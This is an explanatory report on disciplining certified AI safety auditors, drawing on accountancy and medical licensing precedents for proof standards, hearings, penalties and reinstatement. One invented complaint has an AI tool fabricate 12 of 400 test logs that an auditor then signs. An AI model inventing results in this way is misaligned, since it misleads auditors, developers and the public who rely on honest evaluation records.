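| Invented tests | She knowingly reported work that nobody did | Server records, file histories, colleagues' testimony | Revocation |
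| False credentials | She knowingly claimed a qualification or experience she lacked | A reply from the university or employer | Revocation |
| Exam cheating | She knowingly gave or received forbidden help | Messages, matching answers | Cancelled result, with suspension or revocation |
| Leaking secrets | She gave confidential material to someone with no right to it, and it was not a permitted safety warning | Messages, access logs, recipients' testimony | Warning to revocation, depending on intent and danger |
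| Hidden conflict of interest | She knew of a tie she had to declare and left it out | Declarations, share records, job correspondence | Suspension or revocation |
| Disclosed but excessive tie | She declared the tie, but it was too close for her to do the audit | Her declaration, the firm's approval | Removal from the audit, with a warning if she broke a clear rule |

The list in California's SB 813 also includes lapses in cybersecurity. If a thief steals an auditor's unencrypted laptop and finds details of a model's weaknesses on it, the auditor has probably been negligent but has not betrayed anyone. Dismissal by an employer is not on the list of grounds because it does not prove any of them.

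### When a mistake shows incompetence

American regulators do not remove an accountant for every bad decision. The SEC's *Amendment to Rule 102(e) of the Commission's Rules of Practice* (1998) explains that the rule aims to protect the public from future bad work, and that a single error of judgement, even an unreasonable one, may not show that the accountant will make others. The agency also accepted that fear of discipline over an isolated mistake could do harm. An AI auditor who feared this might hedge every conclusion so heavily that her report would be useless.

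The SEC's test for a single "highly unreasonable" lapse measures how far the accountant departed from professional standards, regardless of intent. In the Hyatt Regency case, Missouri's test was whether the engineer showed conscious indifference to a professional duty, which depends on the engineer's attitude.

An AI certification body could use both tests. The SEC's test suits duties that the body has written down, such as keeping test records. Missouri's test works better for a poor choice of method, where no written standard may apply but evidence may show that the auditor saw a warning and ignored it. The SEC expressly ruled out hindsight, and under either test the panel should judge the auditor on what she knew or should have known at the time.

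Repeated negligence is harder to define than it sounds, because busy auditors have more chances to make mistakes. Suppose a reasonably careful auditor makes a serious mistake in 5 per cent of her audits, and that one mistake does not make another more likely. If she signs 20 audits over several years, the chance of at least two mistakes is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ − 20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 26%

Two mistakes in 20 audits are therefore weak evidence against her. Two mistakes in her only two audits would be much stronger evidence, since a careful auditor would get both wrong only once in 400 times. A panel should look at the rate of mistakes, and the body should recheck more of her work before it calls her incompetent.

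### Why unsettled methods make negligence hard to prove

In financial auditing, a panel can often compare the work with a written rule. FindLaw's *Dearlove v. Securities and Exchange Commission* concerns Gregory Dearlove, a partner at the accounting firm Deloitte who led the 2000 audit of Adelphia, a cable television company. Adelphia owed more than $1 billion to businesses linked to its controlling family, and those businesses owed Adelphia more than $1 billion. Adelphia subtracted one sum from the other and reported only the difference, about $3 million, on its balance sheet. Accounting rules allowed this only when the same two parties owed each other money.

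Dearlove argued that the SEC needed an expert to testify about what a reasonable auditor would have done, and that earlier Deloitte partners had approved the same accounting treatment. A federal appeals court rejected both arguments in 2009. It held that the profession's own standards already set the level of care he owed, and that following his predecessors did not excuse him from checking.

An AI panel would seldom have such standards. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, published in August 2026, reviewed 58 documents on auditing how the parts of an AI system work together. Fewer than 5 per cent cited an established standard or certification. The documents contained more than 28 approaches, meant to assess 33 qualities, from accuracy to trust. About two-thirds of the documents proposed or described a method without applying an existing one.

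These figures probably make AI auditing look less settled than it is now. The researchers searched for documents in November 2024, relied mainly on academic databases and left out the international standards themselves. They also studied only one kind of audit, so the figures do not measure how professional evaluators test for dangerous capabilities. Even so, a panel would not find an agreed method in this literature.

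The body could make cases easier to decide by writing down duties that apply whatever method an auditor chooses. She should record which version of the model she tested, keep the raw results, investigate anything that contradicts her conclusion and say what she did not test.

The panel would need experts to judge an auditor's choice of test. It could clear the auditor if a responsible group of testers would have made the same choice, even if others disagreed. This would protect honest auditors who follow a minority view, but it might also protect a bad practice that many testers share. The certifying body could reduce that risk by publishing dated guidance, after which auditors could no longer defend a choice by saying that everyone does it.

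### How certain the panel should be

American licensing boards generally use one of two standards of proof. Under the "preponderance of the evidence" standard, the board must find that the charge is more likely true than not. "Clear and convincing evidence" requires considerably more certainty, though less than a criminal conviction does.

Most states use the lower standard of proof for physicians. In a ruling published by FindLaw, a South Carolina court held that this standard protects physicians adequately, although South Carolina and at least 30 other states use the higher standard for lawyers. Oklahoma requires clear and convincing evidence against anyone with a professional licence, according to Justia's *Johnson v. Bd. Of Gov. of Registered Dentists*. California also requires it to revoke a licence, but Nossaman's *Court of Appeal Chips Away at Constitutional Rights of Professional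 Licensees* describes a dentist who broke the terms of probation and lost a licence under the lower standard.

LexBlog quotes a Vermont statute that applies the lower standard of proof to most teacher discipline and the higher one to revocation and to suspensions of more than a year. This compromise would suit AI auditors. The certifying body could order retraining on fairly good evidence but would need stronger evidence to revoke certification.

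Under this compromise, a panel that thought an auditor had probably lied, but could not meet the higher standard, might suspend her for exactly a year. The body could prevent this by requiring clear and convincing evidence for any finding of dishonesty, whatever the penalty. Some dishonest auditors would then keep their certificates, especially when the developer held the best evidence. That is a drawback, but a finding of dishonesty can ruin an auditor even if the formal penalty is light.

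### What the courts require of a state board

The US Constitution forbids a state to take away someone's property, which can include a professional licence, without due process, meaning a fair procedure. How much procedure is fair depends on a test from a case about disability payments, *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which appears in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976). The Supreme Court weighed:

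- what the person stands to lose
- the risk of a wrong decision, and how much further safeguards would reduce it
- the government's interests, including the cost of those safeguards

The court held that officials could stop Eldridge's payments before a full hearing because he could read the file and reply in writing, the decision depended mainly on medical reports, and he could have a hearing later. But it also said that a person must have some form of hearing before the loss of a property interest becomes final.

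Under this test, an auditor accused of inventing results has a strong claim to a full hearing before she loses her licence. She could lose her livelihood, and the panel may have to decide whether she or a colleague is telling the truth, which is difficult to judge from written statements. An auditor who has not paid her renewal fee needs little more than a letter and a chance to reply.

The test does not determine the standard of proof. The Wisconsin Attorney General's *75 Op. Att'y Gen. 76* (1986) applied the test and, following a New Jersey case about a doctor, concluded that the lower standard was constitutional for professional licences.

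A board may also investigate a case and then judge it. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), a Wisconsin doctor objected that the medical board planned to rule on charges from its own investigation. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that this did not in itself make the board biased. He would have needed to show actual bias, or a situation that made bias too likely, such as a board member with a financial stake in the result.

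Panel members could often have a financial stake in AI auditing cases, because there are so few firms. A member who works for a competitor might gain a client if the accused auditor lost her certificate. The safest course is to exclude competitors and keep investigators off the panel, even where the law does not require it. Wisconsin's board did something similar while the case was going on, by assigning each investigation to one member and keeping the others out of it.

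### What a private certifier owes its members

Constitutional due process generally binds the state, not private organisations. Horty Springer's *Picard v. Am. Bd. of Fam. Med* (2015) reports that a doctor lost a due process claim against the private board that certified family physicians. A private certifier's duties come mainly from its contract with the people it certifies, and courts are reluctant to interfere. A federal judge ruled against two financial planners who sued CFP Board, which certifies their profession, and wrote that courts do not "second guess" how a private body interprets its own rules or weighs evidence, according to InvestmentNews' *Why a federal judge tossed out the Camardas' case* (2015). Venable's *Federal Appeals Court Rules in Favor of Professional Certification Board* (2016) reports that the planners also lost on appeal.

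The First Circuit's *American Board of Internal Medicine v. Salas Rushford* (2024) shows how much freedom this gives a certifier. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) accused Jaime Salas Rushford, a doctor in Puerto Rico, of sending hundreds of its exam questions to a test-preparation teacher before taking the exam in 2009. He denied wrongdoing. In 2012 ABIM told him it intended to revoke his certificate, and its website listed him as "Revocation Recommended" while he could still appeal. By his account, ABIM refused to show him the exam questions, so he could not dispute that the ones he had sent were genuine. An appeal panel reduced the penalty to a seven-year suspension.

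Salas Rushford's contract let the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) revoke his certificate if his behaviour was not "satisfactory to ABIM". The court held that this gave ABIM wide discretion, provided it acted in good faith. Salas Rushford had not given facts that suggested a bad motive, and ABIM had an obvious innocent reason to keep its exam questions secret, so the court dismissed his claims.

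ABIM's procedure was lawful, but an AI certifier should not copy it. Board certification is voluntary for doctors, yet most hospitals require it before a doctor can admit patients, so losing it can be almost as damaging as losing a licence. ABIM could have asked an independent expert to compare his emails with the question bank and report how many questions matched. That would have tested his defence without showing him the questions. ABMS's *Policy on Professional Conduct* tells private medical boards to provide a fair and impartial procedure before they act against a certificate.

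### A case from complaint to appeal

Anyone should be able to complain, and the certification body should open its own cases when a recheck finds a problem. Private medical boards generally let the states that license doctors investigate first and rely on the action those states take, according to *The Effect of State Medical Board Action on ABMS Specialty Board Certification*. Few places have a regulator that licenses AI auditors, so an AI certifier would usually have to find the facts itself. It could save time by relying on any findings already made by a court or another professional body. CFP Board's *Procedural Rules* (2024) have separate provisions for criminal convictions, discipline by other professions and civil findings.

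A screener then asks whether the alleged conduct would break the code and whether any evidence supports the complaint. A developer's complaint that a report was too harsh would fail unless it identified something the auditor did wrong.

If the case goes on, an investigator collects the auditor's working papers and interviews witnesses. The auditor must cooperate as a condition of holding the certificate.

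Emergency suspension should be rare because it penalises someone before anyone has proved the charge. The Massachusetts Bar Association's *The misuse of summary suspension* describes a dentist who got a hearing seven days after his suspension but needed ten months to recover his licence. A criminal complaint against him was dismissed. By then he had lost his office lease and his patients, and he took nearly three years to return to practice. At the time of the Larkin case, Wisconsin limited suspensions without formal proceedings to three months and allowed the board to extend them once.

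An AI certifier could adopt Wisconsin's limit. Even when it has good evidence of serious harm, it should first consider a milder step, such as having another auditor countersign the accused auditor's reports.

Before the hearing, the body sends the auditor a notice that lists each charge, the rule it concerns and the evidence. A well-supported charge can fail because the notice omitted something, as one against Jack Gillum did in the Hyatt case.

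The hearing panel should include practitioners and at least one outsider. The auditor can bring a lawyer, call witnesses and question the body's witnesses. She may still see less evidence than she would in a lawsuit. UNLV's *Professional Licensure* notes that health professionals often have limited rights to obtain documents before a hearing, but cites a Wyoming case in which a board violated due process by withholding an examination report.

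The panel should give written reasons. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* requires the PCAOB to state what the auditor did, which provision she broke and why the penalty is justified. The PCAOB must then report the penalty to the SEC and any state that licenses her, and to the public once no appeal is delaying it. An AI certifier could follow the same rule and keep dismissed charges private unless the auditor wanted them published.

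An appeal should go to people who took no part in the first decision. A PCAOB penalty is usually on hold while the SEC reviews it, but the SEC can lift the hold, and Congress requires a fast procedure for deciding whether to do so. An AI certifier needs a similar power to make a revocation take effect during an appeal when an auditor has invented results and still has clients.

### When the developer holds the evidence

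Even the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees US auditors, can only request documents from an audit firm's clients unless the SEC issues a subpoena. A private body that certifies AI safety professionals would have no subpoena to use if a request were refused.

It could solve part of the problem in advance by requiring a standard clause in every audit contract. The developer would agree to keep the tested version of the model and its server records for a set period, and to let an expert chosen by the panel and bound to secrecy examine them. The expert would tell both sides what she found and answer their questions without revealing how the model works. An auditor who accepted a job without the clause would have to say so in her report.

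Auditors could also protect their own records by sending the certification body a hash of their test logs on the day they sign. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The body could later check whether the logs had changed, without having held any secrets in the meantime. The hash would not show that the logs were true when the auditor made them, so the panel would still need the developer's records to detect fabricated logs.

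If the developer breaks the agreement and refuses access, the panel should not hold that against the auditor. It can decide only the charges that the remaining evidence supports, and state publicly that the developer refused.

### Dividing blame within a team

Nearly two-thirds of the documents in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* describe several groups sharing AI auditing work, typically without making clear who leads or who is responsible for the result. A certification body should require each audit to have a named leader and a signed record of who did what.

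A team leader should answer for what she signed, but not automatically for every lie a colleague tells her. Dearlove led a team of 35 accountants on the audit of Adelphia, which he had rated as unusually risky. The SEC faulted him for his own failure to consider Adelphia's accounting treatment. It barred him from practising before it, but allowed him to apply for reinstatement after four years.

Under the U.S. Code, a supervisor accused of failing to supervise has a defence if the firm had adequate procedures for catching violations, she followed them, and she had no reason to think others were ignoring them. The same rule would work for AI audits. A junior tester who invents a result should be held responsible, and so should a leader who gave her two days to do two weeks' work.

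### Three invented complaints

**The badly prompted model.** An auditor tests whether a model can break into computer networks. Her prompt does not tell the model that it can write and run its own programs. The model completes 2 of 50 tasks, and she reports that it poses little danger. A month after the model's release, another evaluator adds this information to the prompt, and the model completes 31.

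The certification body's guidance told testers to describe the tools available to a model, and the auditor admits she overlooked it. She kept her prompt and all the results, which let the other evaluator find the mistake quickly. The panel finds ordinary negligence. It gives her a warning, orders retraining and requires another auditor to countersign her next three reports. The penalty depends on her work rather than the damage, so it would be the same if the model had never been released.

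Now suppose that before she signed, a colleague had sent her the results of a run with the better prompt, in which the model completed 29 tasks. If she had read the message and ignored it, she would have been consciously indifferent to the danger, and the panel would suspend her for two years. The hearing would focus on whether she had opened the message. If the panel could not establish that by clear and convincing evidence, she would receive the original penalty.

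**The invented logs.** An auditor's report lists 400 test runs, but the developer's server has records of only 388. The logs for the other 12 have timestamps from when the server was switched off. The file history shows that the auditor copied earlier logs and changed the dates. She says that she was short of time and that the model would have passed anyway.

The server records and the file history each indicate that she invented the tests, so the panel has clear and convincing evidence. It revokes her certificate even though only 3 per cent of the results were false, because readers of her report could not have known which ones.

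Suppose instead that she had an AI tool run the tests, and the tool invented the 12 logs. Before signing, she compared 30 of the 400 logs, chosen at random, with the server records, and all 30 matched. She did not lie, so the charge of misconduct fails. Whether she was negligent depends on how much checking she should have done. A random sample of 30 would miss all 12 false logs about 39 per cent of the time. She would have needed to check 88 logs to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

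If the body had not set a minimum sample, the panel should probably clear her and require a corrected report. If it had required a sample of at least 88, she would be negligent. An auditor who let the tool do everything and checked nothing would have a much weaker defence. If she had also claimed to have checked the logs, she would be guilty of misconduct.

Suppose an auditor owns $60,000 of shares in the developer she is auditing and signs a declaration that she has no financial interest in it. A former colleague reports her, and the certification body uses its right under the code to see her share records. They show that she bought the shares directly and checked their value the day before she signed.

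A second auditor repeats the work and agrees with every finding. The accurate report is a reason for leniency, but the panel still revokes the certificate because she knew about the shares and lied about them in writing, and her clients cannot recheck everything else she tells them. If she had owned the shares through a pension fund without knowing it, the panel would have had no grounds to call her dishonest.

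The result would also change if she had declared the shares and her firm had let her lead the audit anyway. The tie would still be too close, so another auditor would have to take over and recheck her work. She would get a warning for accepting the job. The firm would face the more serious charge because it assigned her despite knowing about the shares.

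## Remediation and reapplication

A panel can often deal with an auditor's bad work without revoking the certificate, for example by ordering retraining or requiring a second signature on the auditor's reports. If it does revoke the certificate, the auditor may later ask for it back. Some American accountants can apply to return after a year, while a British doctor must wait five years.

### Which measures mend which faults

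Retraining suits an auditor who lacks a skill, such as one who didn't know that she had to tell a model which tools it could use. It would do little for an auditor who copied old test logs and changed the dates, because she already knew that was wrong.

Supervised practice lets an experienced colleague see the work while there is still time to correct it. One of the orders published with the PCAOB's *In the Matter of Edward Turner, CPA* (2009) concerns Ted Madsen, whom the PCAOB barred in 2015. He had not properly supervised a team in Hong Kong that did most of the work on two of his audits. When the PCAOB let him return in December 2017, he had to work under supervision for a year, give his supervisors a copy of the order and submit evidence that he had complied. The order named David Madsen as his supervisor for public company audits at Madsen & Associates. A certification body would do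 better to choose a supervisor from outside the auditor's firm.

A professional's own managers may be the people who missed the problem. Thomson Reuters' *What Are the Consequences of Auditors Subject to Regulatory Enforcement Actions?* describes a study in which only 40 to 73 per cent of the auditors at fault left their firms, compared with 95 per cent of corporate managers.

A second signature costs less than full supervision. The second auditor can spot a missing test or a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support, but she can't detect a convincingly forged log or undeclared shares. She may also sign without reading, so the certification body should require her to rerun a few tests.

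A review of past work protects people who still rely on the auditor's old reports, and it helps the panel judge whether the fault was isolated. The SEC's *In the Matter of Luther C. Speight, III, CPA* (2023) requires an outside accountant to examine the quality control of Speight's firm and a selection of its audits from the previous two years before the firm can audit public companies again. The reviewer must agree to take no other work from the firm until two years after the review, which removes a reason to be lenient.

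### How other professions let people back

| | Minimum wait | What the applicant must show | Conditions on return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants suspended by the SEC | None in the rule, but individual orders often set one | Good cause | Possible |
| Auditors barred by the PCAOB | Set in the order, if at all | That returning is consistent with the public interest | Possible |
| Doctors removed from the UK register | Five years | Fitness to practise without restrictions | Not allowed |

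Under the SEC rule in the eCFR's *Appearance and practice before the Commission*, a permanently suspended accountant may apply for reinstatement at any time but stays suspended until the SEC grants it "for good cause shown". Under his order, however, Speight must wait three years before applying. The SEC had accused him of falsely stating that he had followed auditing standards in an audit of a school board, which then used his report to sell $120 million of bonds.

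To audit public companies again, Speight must join a registered firm whose PCAOB inspection raised no concerns about how it would supervise him. He must hold an accounting licence, or show that only the suspension prevents him from getting one. He must also swear that he has obeyed the order and is not under investigation for anything else. If his application is complete and the SEC finds nothing against him, it must reinstate him unless that would harm the public interest. If something is missing or untrue, he must explain why he should be reinstated anyway. These conditions mainly test his conduct, since the order doesn't require him to pass an exam or submit new work for review.

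The SEC can also restore an accountant's privileges in stages. It sanctioned Adrian Beamish in 2017, then issued an order in 2019 that let him prepare accounts and audit again (SEC, *Administrative Proceeding File No. 3-17651*). Sureka reports that a later order let him serve on audit committees, the board committees that oversee a company's auditor.

The SEC has recently become more willing to let people return, according to Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *A New Era for Administrative and Penny Stock Bars*. In April 2025 the SEC reinstated two accountants whose orders had required them to wait one and three years before reapplying. The law firm warns that such cases are still few.

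A PCAOB suspension ends automatically, but a bar lasts until the PCAOB grants a petition to end it, according to an SEC document on the PCAOB's rules. In six petitions the PCAOB granted between 2009 and 2018, the minimum wait was one or two years, and the auditors returned between 16 and 35 months after the bar. Those orders cover only successful petitions, so they don't show how many auditors' petitions failed.

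More serious faults did not always bring longer waits. Edward Turner had to wait two years after a careless audit. Stephen Nardi waited only one, although the PCAOB found that he had backdated his initials on audit records and told a manager to alter others. Both men settled their cases, so bargaining may explain the difference. An AI certifier should publish a usual range of waits for each kind of fault, so that auditors with better lawyers don't get shorter waits.

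Most British doctors who lose their registration never apply to have it restored. Milroy, David and Ellson (2020), in *The outcome of applications for restoration to the Medical Register*, examined 76 applications decided between 2012 and mid-2020. Tribunals granted 23 of them, or 30 per cent. In 51 of the 53 refusals, the tribunal said the doctor had not shown insight, meaning an understanding of what she had done wrong. In 42 it said she had not shown that she had put it right, and in 13 it said she had not shown that her knowledge was up to date.

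Of the 23 doctors who returned, 16 had lost their registration for dishonesty and only one for poor performance. Poor performance was a factor in 14 of the refusals. One likely reason is that a doctor barred from practising struggles to prove that she has improved. A British tribunal also can't let her back under supervision, because the law allows only unrestricted registration. An AI certifier could avoid this problem by letting a decertified auditor work on a certified colleague's audits without signing them.

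An engineering board and an engineer can agree on how long he must wait before reapplying, as Colorado's board and Jack Gillum did when they settled on five years after the Hyatt case. That gave him a clear date, but other engineers can learn little from one man's agreement about what they would have to prove.

### How often disciplined professionals offend again

The best figures come from health care. The Washington Medical Commission studied its own cases in *An Evaluation of Clinicians with Subsequent Disciplinary Actions* (2022). In *Why Quantifying Recidivism After Remediation Is So Difficult* (2022), PBI Education followed people who had passed its remedial ethics courses and cited two earlier studies of nurses. The Canadian figure comes from HCPLive's *Canadian Study Finds Small Number of Docs Responsible for Most Disciplinary Actions*.

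| Group | People | Offended again |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors and physician assistants in Washington State, 2008–2020 | 975 | 6.8% |
| Canadian doctors, 2000–2009 | 606 | 8.4% |
| Californian clinicians, 6–11 years after a remedial course | 210 | 2.9% in the same way, 6.7% in another way |
| American nurses, up to five years (two studies) | – | 26.6% and 39% |

These rates are hard to compare because the studies defined repeat offending differently, and all of them miss repeat offenders who were not caught. Many of the clinicians also never stopped working, so the figures are weak evidence about people who return after revocation. That group may be riskier. PBI Education cites a study of physicians in which 9.7 per cent offended again after a mild penalty and more than 20 per cent after a heavier one.

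The Californian figures don't prove that the courses worked, though they look encouraging. PBI Education studied its own customers and left out those who failed. The study had no comparison group, and most clinicians take these courses alongside other penalties. Another 28 of the 210 had further dealings with their regulator, such as giving up a licence, that PBI Education did not count as repeat offences. Some of them may have had no chance to offend again.

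Almost half of the repeat discipline in Washington was for breaching an earlier disciplinary order. Some of those breaches may have been careless. Since 2017, the commission has given each disciplined clinician a compliance officer and regular check-ins. An AI certifier could cheaply do the same for the people it disciplines.

More than half of Washington's repeat offenders worked alone, compared with 7 per cent of the state's clinicians. This supports the SEC's insistence that a returning auditor join a firm that can supervise her, though it doesn't prove that working alone caused them to reoffend.

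The repeat offenders had also received an average of 3.2 complaints before their first penalty. *What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations?* advises boards to keep records of complaints that led to no action and to consider revocation when lesser offences continue after remedial measures.

### Why time served is a poor test in AI

METR has reported that AI models are quickly getting better at skills that matter for AI research, and that these skills are becoming harder to test. An auditor's knowledge can therefore go out of date while she waits to return. Suppose the longest task that models can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need, doubles every 3.6 months. Over a two-year revocation, the increase would be:

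2^(24 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 100

If models could do 20-hour tasks when she lost her certificate, they could do 2,000-hour tasks when she came back, which is about a year of full-time work for a person. Progress may be slower than this, and her knowledge doesn't go out of date in proportion to task length. But many of the tests she knew would probably be too easy to reveal anything.

A long wait before reapplying makes an auditor less competent unless she keeps working in the field. The wait can deter others and show the public that the offence mattered, so a panel should set its length for those reasons alone. Whatever the offence, she should pass the current practical exam before she returns. Her knowledge of evidence and record-keeping will be less out of date, so the exam can concentrate on how to test new models.

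### Two sample routes back

Suppose one auditor loses her certificate for incompetence after rechecks find serious faults in four of her last ten audits. Another loses hers for hiding that she owned $60,000 of shares in the developer she audited, although her report was accurate.

| | Incompetence | Hidden shares |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest application | After six months | After two years |
| Before applying | Training in the skills she lacked | A full account of the shares and of any other ties |
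| Exam | Current practical exam | Current practical exam |
| First year back | Three audits without signing, then three with a second signature | Team member only, with her declarations checked against share records |
| Later limits | Extra rechecks for two years | No audits of that developer for five years |

The incompetent auditor has a short wait because delay won't improve her work. The main test of whether she has improved is her six audits in the first year, and someone should recheck every one. If she still made serious mistakes in 40 per cent of her audits, the chance that all six would be free of them is only about 5 per cent (0.6⁶). If she had cut that rate only to 20 per cent, the chance would be 26 per cent, so the extra rechecks continue after she signs alone.

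At 150 hours each, the figure assumed earlier for the illustrative certification body, six rechecks would take 900 hours, more than half of one employee's year. Her supervisor could do most of the checking during the audits, leaving the body to repeat only one or two audits in full. If she failed again, she would go back to supervised work, and another failure after that would end her return.

The auditor who hid her shares already knows how to audit, and neither retraining nor a second signature would reveal what she owns. She waits longer to reapply because other auditors might hide their shares if the penalty were slight.

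Her written account matters because the panel can compare it with the original case. Kingsley Napley (2017) describes a British doctor, removed for dishonesty, whose explanations in 2017 differed from those he had given ten years earlier. An honest person's memory can change, but a new story that removes the blame is a bad sign. Remorse is easier to fake, and Milroy and her co-authors cite the legal scholar Paula Case, who has called the exchange of remorse and insight at such hearings "contrived". The panel should therefore give more weight to share records than to an apology.

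If her first year's declarations were accurate, she could lead audits of other developers. If she made even one deliberately false declaration, she would permanently lose her certification as an auditor.

### What happens to clients and past reports

When a panel revokes an auditor's certificate, another certified auditor should take over any unfinished audits. The new auditor can reuse the raw test results if the developer's records confirm them. Clients should get a short extension of any legal deadline, since most of them will have done nothing wrong.

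How an auditor's finished reports should be treated depends on what she did wrong. If she reported tests she never ran, nobody should rely on any of her reports until someone has repeated the important work, much as the SEC stopped companies from using BF Borgers' audits in new annual reports. If she was incompetent, the certification body should mark her reports as under review and start with those on the models that are still most widely used. If she hid that she owned shares in one developer, the body should first review her reports on that company and its competitors.

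The auditor's firm or its insurer should pay for the repeated work. If the developer knew about the fault and did not report it, the developer should pay instead.

The public register should show the revocation, the reason for it and any later reinstatement. A client could then see that an auditor is allowed to work but once had her certification revoked, and decide how closely to check her report.

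### Whether some conduct should rule out return

Under British guidance for tribunals, crimes such as murder, rape, human trafficking and blackmail will generally rule out a doctor's return, however much time has passed. Blake Morgan's *General Medical Council v Shekhar Chandra* reports a 2018 ruling that tribunals must consider public confidence and professional standards as well as how far the doctor has reformed. The tribunal in that case reconsidered and still let the doctor return.

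Three kinds of conduct by AI auditors seem serious enough for permanent exclusion: selling details of a model's weaknesses to someone who means to exploit them, knowingly hiding a danger that could kill people, and lying to clients or the certification body again after reinstatement. Milroy and colleagues found one doctor who was removed, restored and then removed again for dishonesty. The doctor's two later applications failed.

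People can change, and a small field may need their skills, which is a good reason to keep the list of grounds for permanent exclusion short. Someone who is permanently excluded could still use her technical knowledge in work where others can check the results.

Even permanent exclusions need an exception for mistakes. If the SEC suspends an accountant because of a criminal conviction and a court reverses the conviction, the SEC must reinstate her when she applies, provided no other ground for suspension remains. An AI certifier should likewise reopen a case when new evidence undermines the original finding, without requiring the auditor to show remorse for something she may not have done.
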